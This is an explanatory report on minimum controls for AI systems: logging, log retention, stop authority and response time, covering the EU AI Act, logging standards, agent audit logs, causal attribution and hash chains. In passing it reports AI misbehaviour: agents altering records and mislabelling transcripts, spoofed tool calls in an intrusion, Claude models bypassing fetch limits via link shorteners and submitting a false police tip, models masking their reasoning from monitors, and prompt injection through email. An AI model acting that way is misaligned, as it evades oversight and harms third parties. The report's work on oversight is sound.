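# Minimum requirements for logging, log retention and emergency shutdown of AI systems

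## What a minimum set of controls for AI systems means

A minimum set of controls for an AI system is the smallest set of arrangements that lets people find out what the system did and stop it. It specifies what the system logs, how long its operators keep the logs, who may halt the system, and how fast a halt takes effect. Lawmakers in Europe, the United States and Asia have written rules on some of these, but none of the main frameworks combines all four in one requirement.

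An invented case shows what the four parts are for. An online retailer runs an AI agent overnight to merge duplicate entries in its customer database. The retailer bought the agent from a software vendor, which built it on a language model from an AI laboratory. At 1:10 one night, the agent misapplies a matching rule and starts deleting real customers' records, about two every second. At 2:00, a night-shift technician sees the database shrinking but does not know why. By the time the office opens at 8:00, about 49,000 records are gone. Learning what happened and stopping the agent both depend on controls that were in place before the deletions began.

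### The four parts

Somebody first has to find out whether the agent deleted the missing records. The database shows only that rows have disappeared, and an employee, an intruder or a faulty backup script could have removed them. A log is a record of events that the system makes automatically while it runs. If it includes each deletion, the time, and the instruction the agent was following, it shows whether the agent was responsible. The system has to make this record during the night, because nobody can produce it the next morning.

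The log must also still exist when someone looks for it. Suppose the agent had deleted thirty records a night and the first customer had complained after six weeks. If the retailer overwrote its logs every seven days, staff would see only the last week of deletions and could not tell when they began. The retention period (how long the retailer must keep a log) therefore has to be longer than the detection lag (the time between the harm and someone responsible noticing it).

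The technician may well be able to stop the agent, for instance by revoking its database password, but still hesitate because a halt could leave thousands of entries half merged and nobody has told them whether the decision is theirs. They lack stop authority, the recognised right to order or carry out a halt.

The sooner the agent is halted, the more records are saved. By two o'clock it has deleted about 6,000, so halting it then saves some 43,000. Waiting until eight for a manager saves none. The response time runs from the harmful event to an effective halt and consists of detection, decision and execution. Here detection takes fifty minutes, the decision six hours, and execution perhaps a second.

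Each part is of little use without the others. If the retailer has good logs but no way to halt the agent, it can record the loss accurately but cannot stop it. Without logs, the technician may shut down the wrong program, and in the morning nobody can tell which records to restore or whether it is safe to restart the agent. Organizations can stop an incident without identifying its source. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, stopped an intrusion without knowing that it came from OpenAI's agents.

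Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, examined 1,213 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found that in roughly 80% of them nobody and nothing stopped the system. Many of those systems could have been stopped, and the reason nobody did so varied with the type of harm. In cases of deepfakes, fraud or biased risk scoring, someone usually had a practical means of intervening but no clear authority to use it. In cases involving vehicles, robots and agents, the means were mostly lacking. Two language models from different laboratories coded the cases under a protocol that Perez fixed in advance, and the database holds only reported harms, so the 80% figure is a weak guide to AI use at large. The split between missing authority and missing means is more useful, because it suggests that a rule supplying only one of them would leave many cases unchanged.

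Having both the means and the authority to stop a system does not guarantee that people will stop it quickly. Perez recounts a February 2026 accident at a transit station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man fell at the foot of an escalator and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and he died ten days later. A marked stop button that anyone may press was beside them, but no one pressed it until a transit employee stopped the escalator.

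### "Minimum viable"

The four parts make up a control surface, meaning the points at which people can observe an AI system or act on it. "Minimum viable" comes from the software business, where a minimum viable product is the simplest version that customers can use. A minimum viable control surface is likewise the smallest one that still works. As a rough test, an element belongs in it if removing that element would prevent people from learning what the system did or from stopping it in time.

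Best practice, unlike a minimum set of controls, is what a careful organisation would do with enough time and money. It might hire people to attack the agent before release, buy tools that help to explain the model's outputs, or bring in outside auditors. Any of these might have helped the retailer, but the technician could have halted the agent without them, though not without a means of halting it and the right to use it.

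It is debatable whether four parts are enough. Perez divides the problem of stopping a system into four different parts: what can technically be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. The last two have no separate place in the list above, but they matter to the technician, who cannot tell from a shrinking database alone that something is wrong, because a job that merges duplicates should shrink it. The simplest answer is to treat them as conditions of stop authority, since people can make little use of a right to halt a system if they don't know when to use it.

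A "minimum viable control surface" is a set of requirements that every covered system must meet and that stricter rules may exceed. The term is not established in law, and anyone who wants such a baseline has to assemble it from statutes, standards and proposals written for other purposes.

### Systems, models, agents and the people responsible

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. This definition applies to the Act's record-keeping rule, *Article 12*. A model is the trained core of such a system, a very large set of numbers that determines how inputs become outputs. The retailer's system consists of the laboratory's model, the vendor's software around it,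 and the password that gives the system access to the database.

Statutes differ in how they distinguish models from systems. The text of California's law in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines an "artificial intelligence model" in terms very close to the European definition of a system. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning.

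An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts through tools such as code, browsers or payment services. Perez distinguishes agents from ordinary chatbots by these tools, which let an agent delete a record rather than only describe how to delete it. Autonomy ranges from tools that propose each action and wait for a person to approve it to systems that run continuously, subject only to a human override. The retailer's agent was close to the high end of this range, since everyone who knew about it was asleep.

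The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. So the vendor is the provider of the agent, the retailer is the deployer, and the laboratory is the provider of the underlying model. If the retailer had built the agent itself, it would have been both provider and deployer.

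American statutes use "deploy" in a different sense. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, like the Californian law, defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party, so the laboratory, not the retailer, deploys the model.

### Control and oversight

Many people, including people who draft laws, use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes them by time and level. Control acts on the system itself, before or during operation, to prevent a failure. Examples are a permission that keeps an agent from deleting more than a hundred records in a night, and a technician cutting the agent off. Oversight comes afterwards, or takes place at the level of policy and management, and serves to detect a failure, repair it, or give someone a reason to prevent the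 next one. This includes reading the logs the next day, restoring the records, and renegotiating with the vendor. Manheim and Homewood call the two together "supervision".

The distinction goes back to work on company boards, which defines control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". A board that only watches others lacks that capacity, as does a retailer that only reads logs.

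Some arrangements are borderline. An alarm that detects an unusual number of deletions and wakes a technician is oversight in this scheme, but it prevents nothing unless the technician has a control to use. Manheim and Homewood conclude that preventive oversight always requires control. They also concede that the classification depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A human inspector at the end of an automated production line can count as an overseer of the machine or as a component of a larger system that includes both. They leave that choice to management and ask management to document it.

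Logs and retention mainly serve oversight, while stop authority and response time belong to control. A control surface covers both, so it is broader than "control" in Manheim and Homewood's sense. On their account, control requires either limits defined in advance or a person able to judge in real time, and an employee whose job is to approve whatever the computer has already decided provides neither. They also hold that reviewing logs helps only if the reviewer can recognise an error in them. The retailer had neither basis for control, because nobody had set a limit on deletions and the technician could not tell a fault from routine work.

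### The main frameworks

Four of the relevant frameworks are binding law today, and a fifth soon will be. The EU AI Act is a regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. California's SB 53, a state statute, has required developers of frontier models to make safety disclosures since 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026. China has no single AI act but has binding rules for particular services, including the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023. Korea's AI Framework Act has been in force since 22 January 2026.

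Two others are voluntary guidance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Singapore's government launched its framework on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026) and revised it that May. Singapore's is the only one of the seven that deals specifically with agents.

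The law on halting AI systems is limited. Perez surveyed forty instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None fully specifies how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again. The American state laws require reporting, assessment and disclosure, but give no one the power to halt a running system. Anthropic withdrew two models from all users in June 2026 because of a government export-control order.

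None of this would have helped the retailer much. The Californian and New York laws bind the laboratory, and their incident reports cover matters such as deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk. Both statutes define catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or of more than a billion dollars in damage. A loss of customer records falls well short of these thresholds. The retailer could have used the NIST and Singaporean documents to work out what to prepare, but they are voluntary.

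### High-risk systems and the European deferral

The EU AI Act has the most detailed duties on logging and halting, but they cover only "high-risk" systems. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, and an AI system may be high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product. Annex III lists sensitive uses, and the National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Whether a system is high-risk therefore depends on what it is for, not on how powerful or autonomous it is. An agent that sorts job applications would probably be high-risk, while one that tidies a customer database probably would not.

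Article 12 requires high-risk systems to have the technical means to record events automatically over their lifetime, and Article 14 requires that a person can interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. These duties were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and adopted by the European Parliament and the Council on 8 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

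The legislature explained in the recitals, the explanatory part of the regulation, that the technical standards and guidance providers needed to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise providers. It judged that keeping the old date would have raised costs more than was justified. These reasons concern readiness and leave the duties themselves in place, and the legislature affirmed in the recitals that the level of protection should not fall.

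Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, points out that the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. A job applicant rejected with the help of a high-risk system may already ask the employer to explain the decision, but the duty to equip the system with logs that could support an explanation is delayed until December 2027.

A high-risk system that is on the market before the new date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If at least one unit was lawfully sold before that date, the exemption also covers later units of the same model. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. Private employers have no such deadline, so a hiring system first sold in November 2027 could stay outside the logging duty for as long as its design did not change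 significantly.

An AI agent can reach a decision through many model calls, searches and tool uses. Mahale observes that nobody has yet established what the records of such a decision must contain for an investigator to work out which step caused the outcome.

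## What an AI system's log must record

People use the word "log" for several kinds of record, which are not equally useful after an incident. Strictly, a log is the record that the system itself produces automatically. An audit record is a log entry that is structured and protected well enough for an outsider to use as evidence. A debugging trace is the detailed output that developers switch on to find a fault. They may change its format or switch it off at any time, so it may not cover the incident. Technical documentation describes how the system works in general, and the provider writes it before the system goes on the market.

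Suppose the retailer runs another agent to handle refunds, and the documentation includes a diagram in which the agent consults the refund policy before it pays anyone. Only the log can show that on 3 June the agent consulted a version of the policy that the retailer had withdrawn in March. Mahale finds that Annex IV of the AI Act requires the technical documentation to explain how a system's software components feed into each other, but that no provision requires a record of how they did so on a particular occasion.

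CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the European text of a draft international standard on AI logging, would have the system's documentation explain which events the system records and why, how accurate the timestamps are, and what happens when the memory for logs is full. Without this information, a reader cannot tell whether a gap in the log means that nothing happened or that the system was not set up to record what happened.

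### Article 12

Article 12(1) of the EU AI Act contains the general duty to make high-risk systems capable of automatic logging. Under Article 12(2), this capability must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or which may amount to a substantial modification of it;
- helping with post-market monitoring, the provider's duty to keep checking how the system performs after sale;
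- letting the deployer monitor the system in operation.

If a hiring system begins to reject nearly every applicant over fifty, its log should contain enough information for the provider and the employer to notice.

These purposes determine how detailed the log has to be, and Mahale points out that they all concern the system as a whole. A provider could log enough to serve them all and still be unable to tell which search, tool call or model step decided a contested application. The Act's provisions on documentation and record-keeping for high-risk systems do not contain the words "agent", "multi-agent" or "orchestration". A model that works with several tools counts as a single AI system.

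Article 12(3) of the Act has the only list of fields a log must contain, and it applies only to systems for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a watch list. Their logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the database against which the system checked its input, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. A court can use these fields to reconstruct how the police used the system. The Act prescribes no minimum content for credit scoring, hiring and every other use in Annex III, whereas aviation rules list what a flight recorder must capture.

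The international standard's drafters concede that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and that the answer changes over time. This is a reason to leave the content open. But under Article 12 the provider, who may be at fault, decides how much detail its own log contains. Since August 2026, Article 73(6) has also required providers to investigate serious incidents, without specifying which records they should use. A short mandatory core that providers can add to would meet both concerns, and Article 12(3) shows that the legislature can write one.

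### The two logging standards

A harmonised standard is the obvious place for the missing detail. Once the European Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. Mahale found that the Commission's specification for the logging standard is 32 words long. In it, the Commission tells the standards bodies to cover all the elements of Article 12, which is the article that lacks the detail.

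According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the standards bodies divided the work on logging between ISO/IEC 24970, which supplies the technical specification, and the European prEN 18229-1, which fits that specification to the AI Act.

In the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, a log entry can consist of a timestamp, a source identifier, an event type code, the data itself and a severity level. The draft groups events to log under ordinary operation (errors, unusual inputs, user requests and their outcomes), automated monitoring (such as signs of bias or gradual drift in the model's behaviour) and human oversight. Providers select from these events according to risk. They have to make it possible to link entries only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible.

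CEN's *prEN 18229-1* groups events by the purposes in Article 12 and sets rules for how the provider chooses which to log. The provider must examine the hazardous situations it has identified, and its findings determine further requirements. For example, if the harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify and attribute that harm. The draft also counts the absence of an expected change as an event. This matters for agents because the most important fact in a case can be that an approval was never given.

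This standard probably won't settle the question Mahale raises. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An agent's logs could meet that definition without showing which step led it to pay out the wrong refund, because the agent would still be running the version on the market and doing the job it was built for.

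Neither text gives providers a presumption of conformity yet. The European draft went out to national standards bodies for comment and voting in May 2026. Mahale records that round as ending on 20 August, and CEN lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date. The standard may be published sooner. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary exception that lets an AI standard skip the final vote if the comment round goes well, in which case the drafters deal with the comments in the next version.

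ISO/IEC 24970, the logging standard, reached its final draft by June 2026. The German standards body DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, now designates it ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still lists the European version as a final draft. The first standard ready for the Act covers quality management, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert reports that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. If the logging standard appears on its listed date, providers of Annex III systems will have about six months to adapt before Article 12 applies to them.

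### Is there a common baseline?

The texts only partly support the conclusion that regulators and standards bodies around the world are converging on one baseline, in which logs are automatic, tamper-evident (so that any later change shows) and complete enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. Article 12 requires automatic logging but does not mention tamper evidence, and its three purposes do not call for reconstructing each decision.

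In its AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, asks operators of large-model services to keep operational logs of system and user activity. The national computer emergency centre, CNCERT/CC, has recommended a complete log-auditing mechanism for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. Both measures are broad and address the people who run a system, while Article 12 concerns how the provider designs it.

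Private standards are more specific but differ from one another. AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents, and myctrl.tools' *Log model activity* reproduces its control on logging. The control is mandatory and gives inputs, processing steps, outputs and metadata as examples of what to capture. It classes measures that reveal tampering as supplemental, so a company can apparently pass without them. HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies information security, lists six fields: the input, its date and time, the user account, the origin of the request, the output and the model version. The list omits processing steps, and HITRUST leaves the protection of logs to each organisation's policy.

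Pillar Security, a vendor, recommends recording reasoning, tool calls and messages between agents. Its page *Insufficient AI and Agent Interaction Logging* connects poor logging with ASI08, an item on OWASP's list of security risks for agents that concerns failures spreading from one agent to others. OWASP is a non-profit that describes risks and ways to reduce them, and it cannot impose requirements.

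There is wide agreement that AI systems should keep logs that can be used for investigations, but not on which fields to record or on tamper evidence, so anyone who wants a baseline will have to choose the fields. A company could meet HITRUST's requirement without logging the processing steps expected under AIUC-1, and a provider could meet Article 12 without logging the exact input and output that HITRUST requires.

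### What agents add

HITRUST's six fields suit a system that receives a question and returns an answer. An agent takes many actions between the two, often using someone else's authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five layers: the human user, the organisation that operates the agent, the main agent that plans the work, any sub-agents, and the tool at the end, such as a database or a payment service. For each tool call, the record should let a reader determine whose authority the agent was using, for what task, through which chain of delegation, on what target and within what limits. The agent's password is not enough to establish this, because the agent may use the same password whoever made the request.

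Surapani and colleagues also want the record to show where the agent's information came from, because a tool can supply instructions as well as carry them out. If an agent reads a customer's inbox and an email contains an attacker's instructions, the agent may follow them with the customer's authority. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and concluded that few documented deployments can reliably trace each consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let someone contest it afterwards.

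*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), by two employees of the software company JFrog, proposes a field-by-field log format, mainly for coding agents. Each session's log must identify the session, the product in which the model runs (its "harness") and the harness version, and must give every event an identifier, a type and a time. A separate signed statement about the finished work must name an accountable owner. Fields for the model, the session that started this one, and human reviewers are optional. The format distinguishes the model requested from the model that ran, because a general model name can refer to different dated versions. The paper reports no trial of the format.

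A minimum standard should make some of the optional fields compulsory, including the model version and the parent session. Investigators need the model version to tell whether an update introduced a fault. If a sub-agent deleted a file, they need the parent session to trace who gave the order.

The log entry for a tool call should come from the tool, or from software the call has to pass through, because an agent's own statement that it called a tool is weak evidence. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined.

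A minimum log would then contain the following for each step in which an agent reads from or acts on something outside the model:

- the time, the case to which the step belongs, and the earlier step whose output it used;
- the agent or person that acted, with the versions of the model and the surrounding software;
- the person or organisation on whose authority it acted, and the permission it relied on;
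- the exact input, the target and the result, including refusals and errors;
- any human approval, together with what the approver saw;
- the version of any policy that governed the step.

Most of these requirements come from HITRUST's fields, Surapani and colleagues' questions about authority, and Mahale's conditions for reconstructing the order of a run's steps. This report adds a record of what the approver saw, because an approval means little if nobody knows what the person was approving.

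### A wrong refund in five steps

On 3 June a customer tells the retailer's refund agent that a kettle arrived broken. The kettle cost €40 and came in the same order as a €400 coffee machine, which works. Version 4 of the refund policy covers only the damaged item. Version 3, which the retailer withdrew in March, covered the whole order. The agent pays the customer €440.

| Step | Log entry | Question it answers |
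|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | 14:02:10, case R-207, entry 1. Customer account 8831, logged in. Message: kettle arrived broken. Order 5512. | Who asked for what? |
| 2. Search | 14:02:12, entry 2, uses entry 1. Refund agent 2.3, model version of 12 May. Searched policies for "damaged goods". Received refund policy, version 3. | Which rule did the agent have in front of it? |
| 3. Delegation | 14:02:15, entry 3, uses entries 1 and 2. Refund agent asked calculation agent 1.1 for the amount. Permission: read orders. Result: €440. | Which agent set the amount, and what else could it have done? |
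| 4. Approval | 14:03:40, entry 4, uses entry 3. Employee 17 saw "damaged item, €440" and approved after four seconds. | Who agreed, and on what information? |
| 5. Payment | 14:03:45, entry 5, uses entries 3 and 4. Refund agent called the payment service: €440 to account 8831. Permission: up to €500 with approval. Result: paid. | What happened outside the system, and did the agent have permission? |

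Someone who saw only entry 5 would find nothing wrong, because the payment was within the limit and a person had approved it. HITRUST's six fields would record the text that went into the model, probably including the old policy, but they might leave out the employee and the payment service. With the full log, the retailer can trace the mistake to entry 2, then search its other logs for "version 3" to find every customer whose refund may be wrong. Entry 4 shows another weakness, since the employee had no list of the items and could hardly have noticed the mistake.

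Refunds are not among the Act's high-risk uses, so Article 12 would probably not require any of these entries.

Even this log does not prove that the old policy caused the overpayment, because the calculation agent may add up the whole order whatever the policy says. To find out, somebody has to rerun the case with the other policy and see whether the amount changes.

### Which step caused the outcome

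Running a case again is harder than it sounds, because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random. Mahale shows the difficulty with an artificial chain of four steps, simple enough to work out by hand. Each step produces a 0 or a 1. In order, they are an idle step that affects nothing, a search, another idle step and an action. The idle steps and the search are coin tosses. The action copies the result of the search nine times in ten and otherwise does the opposite. The outcome is the average of the search and the action:

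outcome = ½ × search + ½ × action

In the run under investigation, the search and the action both came out as 1, so the outcome was 1. To score a step, the investigator reruns that step and the later ones, allowing different results, and compares the average new outcome with the original one.

Suppose first that the later steps run with new randomness. If the search chooses again, it produces a 1 half the time, and so does the action. The average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5, so the search scores −0.50. If the opening idle step chooses again, the search also chooses again because it comes later. The average again falls to 0.5, so the idle step also scores −0.50, even though it affects nothing. Mahale proves that the two scores are equal on every run of this chain, so no threshold on the size of the score can separate the two steps.

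Now suppose the later steps reuse their original random draws. Redrawing the opening idle step leaves the search at 1 and changes nothing else, so the idle step scores 0. Redrawing the search gives 0 half the time. The action then copies that 0 and the outcome drops to 0, so the search keeps its score of −0.50.

| Step | Score with new randomness | Score with the original randomness |
|---|---|---|
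| Opening idle step | −0.50 | 0 |
| Search | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Later idle step | −0.05 | 0 |
| Action | −0.05 | −0.05 |

An ordinary log records inputs, outputs and times but not the random draws, so it supports only the misleading version of the test. Mahale proposes also recording the key the system used to generate each random choice. This takes no extra work if developers plan for it from the start, but they cannot add it afterwards.

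The record needs the versions of the model, software and hardware as well as the key. Mahale cites an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times on the setting meant to remove randomness and still produced 80 different answers, because the load on the servers affected the calculation. The record also needs a copy of any outside data as it stood when the agent read it, and a mark on any tool that nobody should run a second time, such as the payment service.

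Replaying a run with its original random draws can give a score of zero to a step that affected the outcome. In about one run in ten, the action does the opposite of the search. If an investigator replays such a run with the same draws, the action contradicts the search every time, so one of them is always 1 and the other 0. The outcome stays at 0.5 and the search scores zero, even though it supplies half of the outcome. When Mahale held the action fixed and changed only the search, the outcome moved by 0.25. The two influences cancel exactly only when they are equally strong, and the cancellation disappeared at the five other weightings Mahale tried. A step that always makes the same choice also scores zero, because choosing again changes nothing.

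"Which step caused it?" can also have two meanings. An earlier method, by Jaineet Shah, selects the last step that still made a difference, which was the action in all 60 runs of the chain. Selecting the step with the largest score, using the original randomness, gave the search in 52 of those runs. In the refund case, the first approach corresponds to the payment, where the loss became final, and the second to the search for the policy, where the mistake may have begun. A company that names a cause needs to say which meaning it is using.

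These results are mathematical and concern only a toy chain. Mahale designed a study of real decision records but had no live system on which to run it, and no provider has tried the proposed record. The result shows that ordinary logs can mislead people about causes, but not how often they do. That seems too little to justify requiring every AI system to be replayable. The minimum should include the order of the steps and the versions involved, and Mahale reports that most monitoring tools can already recover the sequence of steps. Random keys are worth requiring where people have a right to contest the decision, although a retailer that rents its model from a laboratory would need the laboratory's help. The minimum can leave out the most expensive item on Mahale's list, the probabilities of the different words a model could have chosen.

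### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators would like to have it. Pillar Security describes an agent whose log contains a call to a sensitive tool but none of the reasoning behind it, so nobody can reconstruct why the agent made the call. Kainan and Hershman include the chain of thought in their session log. In the refund case, an investigator who found a line such as "the policy refunds the whole order" would have gone straight to entry 2 and would have had some evidence that the old policy had influenced the agent.

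Written reasoning is becoming less dependable, however. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. If every log had to contain reasoning, that field would be empty for some steps and misleading for others. Signing the log would not help, because, as Kainan and Hershman point out, a signature shows who produced a record but not whether its contents are true.

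A log without written reasoning still shows what the agent did, with what information and on whose authority, so a minimum should not require a system to produce reasoning. When a system produces it anyway, the operator should keep it with the other entries, because the institute also found that no other method can yet fully replace it. Investigators can use it as a lead and check it against the tool calls. If the refund agent wrote that it had applied version 4 of the policy but entry 2 shows that it received version 3, they should rely on entry 2.

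## How logs are protected, read and handed over

Log entries about a refund help an auditor only if none is missing or altered. Someone must also read them early enough to act, and the people who need them must be able to get them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) traces this concern to Saltzer and Schroeder's principles of secure design, under which a system that cannot prevent a compromise should at least record it reliably.

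### Capture outside the agent's reach

Even if the tools write the log entries, an agent that holds a password to the log files can change them afterwards. Anthropic's case studies of misbehaving models include an agent that altered records and one that mislabelled a transcript. The retailer's duplicate-merging agent could delete log entries without any bad intent, simply because two of them looked alike.

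The usual remedy is a separate program that every action has to pass through. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes one called PunkGo, for agents on personal computers. A small trusted core receives each request from the agent, checks it against the agent's permissions and commits it to a log that the agent cannot edit. The design assumes that the agent might behave in any way and relies only on the core's record of its actions. In Zhang's measurements, the core took a median of less than 1.3 milliseconds per action and handled about 400 actions a second. Most agents spend far longer than that waiting for the model, so the added delay is a poor reason to leave out such a program.

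A gate can log only the requests that pass through it, in the form it receives them. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that several Claude models used free link-shortening services to get around a length limit in their tool for fetching web pages. A log of only the address the tool received would show the shortening service and not the site the model reached, so the entry needs to include the final destination.

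An operator also has to decide what happens when logging itself fails, for instance because a disk is full. In Tallam's architecture, an action goes ahead only after every control that applies to it has confirmed completion. If operators treated the log as one of those controls, an agent that could not make an entry could not act, so a full disk would stop all refunds. Blocking actions in this way seems justified for payments and deletions, which are hard to reverse, but probably not for drafting a reply that an employee will read anyway.

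### How a hash chain exposes changes

Suppose an employee tries to hide the €440 refund by changing it in the log to €40, the amount the customer should have received. A hash chain can expose the change. A hash function turns any text into a short number, called its fingerprint, and each entry in the chain contains the fingerprint of the previous entry.

A toy rule shows how the links work. Each entry's fingerprint is calculated by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7, adding the refund amount and keeping the last three digits. The first entry uses zero as the previous fingerprint.

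| Entry | Refund | Fingerprint it carries | Calculation | Its own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €440 | 000 | 0 × 7 + 440 = 440 | 440 |
| 2 | €25 | 440 | 440 × 7 + 25 = 3,105 | 105 |
| 3 | €60 | 105 | 105 × 7 + 60 = 795 | 795 |

When the employee changes entry 1 to €40, its fingerprint becomes 040, but entry 2 still contains 440. Anyone who repeats the calculation sees the mismatch. The employee can change the 440 in entry 2 to 040, but then entry 2's fingerprint becomes 305, while entry 3 still contains 105. Changing that number to 305 as well changes the last fingerprint from 795 to 195.

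The toy rule is easy to cheat because a refund of €1,440 has the same fingerprint as one of €440. Real systems use much stronger functions. Zhang's design uses one called SHA-256 and assumes that nobody can find two different texts with the same fingerprint.

Even with a strong function, the employee who repairs every link ends up with a consistent chain. Anyone who holds the whole chain can do this, including the retailer. The fraud shows only if someone outside the company already has the number 795. So the retailer has to give the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as an auditor, before any dispute begins. Zhang concedes the same weakness in PunkGo, where a person with full administrator rights can stop the core, edit the stored entries and rebuild the log. Zhang leaves the defences, special hardware and fingerprints held elsewhere, to future work.

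A lodged fingerprint protects only the entries made before it. If the retailer lodges one each midnight, the employee has until midnight to rewrite the day's entries or delete the last few, because a shortened chain is still valid. An operator could also keep two versions of the log and show one to the auditor and the other to a regulator, and the two would find out only by comparing fingerprints.

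Fingerprints cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the agent had paid €440 without making an entry, the chain would run straight from the previous refund to the next one, and every link would match. The retailer would have to find the missing payment in someone else's records, such as the bank's. The links would also match if an entry was false when it was written.

PunkGo arranges its fingerprints in a Merkle tree instead of a chain. It combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint, the root, represents the whole log. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the operator hands over that entry and one fingerprint from each level of the tree. The tree for a log of 10,000 entries has 14 levels, so the proof needs 14 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes, the figure Zhang reports. With a simple chain, the auditor would have to recompute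 every later link. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, has used Merkle trees on billions of certificates.

A plain hash chain is enough to make a log tamper-evident if someone outside the company regularly receives the latest hash, so a minimum standard need not require a hash tree. Without that outside copy, the chain protects the log against the agent and junior staff but not against the company, which may have to answer for what the log contains.

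### The Philadelphia police tip

A protected log can still go unread for months. On 18 July 2026, at 11:27 p.m., Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police website. In an automated test, the model was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. The tip's supposed sender claimed to have seen someone matching the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. According to Search Engine Journal, the model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

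According to the police timeline in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted. It then stopped the test, and it told the police on 7 October, nine days after the discovery. The police called the delay "unacceptable" in a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

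Two records of the event had existed since July. Anthropic had the transcript of the run, which was detailed enough for the company to conclude that the model had apparently been producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. The police had the website's tip records. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that, after Anthropic told the police about the submission, they found it in those records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The sender had left the name and contact fields blank, so the police had little reason to suspect a machine. Anthropic could not have learned from the transcript whether a detective had followed up the tip.

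The delay therefore came from reading the logs, and Anthropic's other reviews that summer show why that is hard. On 23 July, five days after the tip, Anthropic began searching transcripts of its cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached the real internet. It searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic later acknowledged that the search had missed a set of transcripts it should have included. Staff noticed the missing set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

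Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out the 9.2 million, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The company reported in September that it had found no further incidents as serious as the four break-ins. It discovered the Philadelphia tip later that month. A search for break-ins could easily miss a form on a public website, because the model did not have to break in to fill it out.

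Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, groups the newly found cases into four kinds: using a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and the link-shortening already mentioned. The company judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact. It was still scanning transcripts when it published the report and expected to disclose more.

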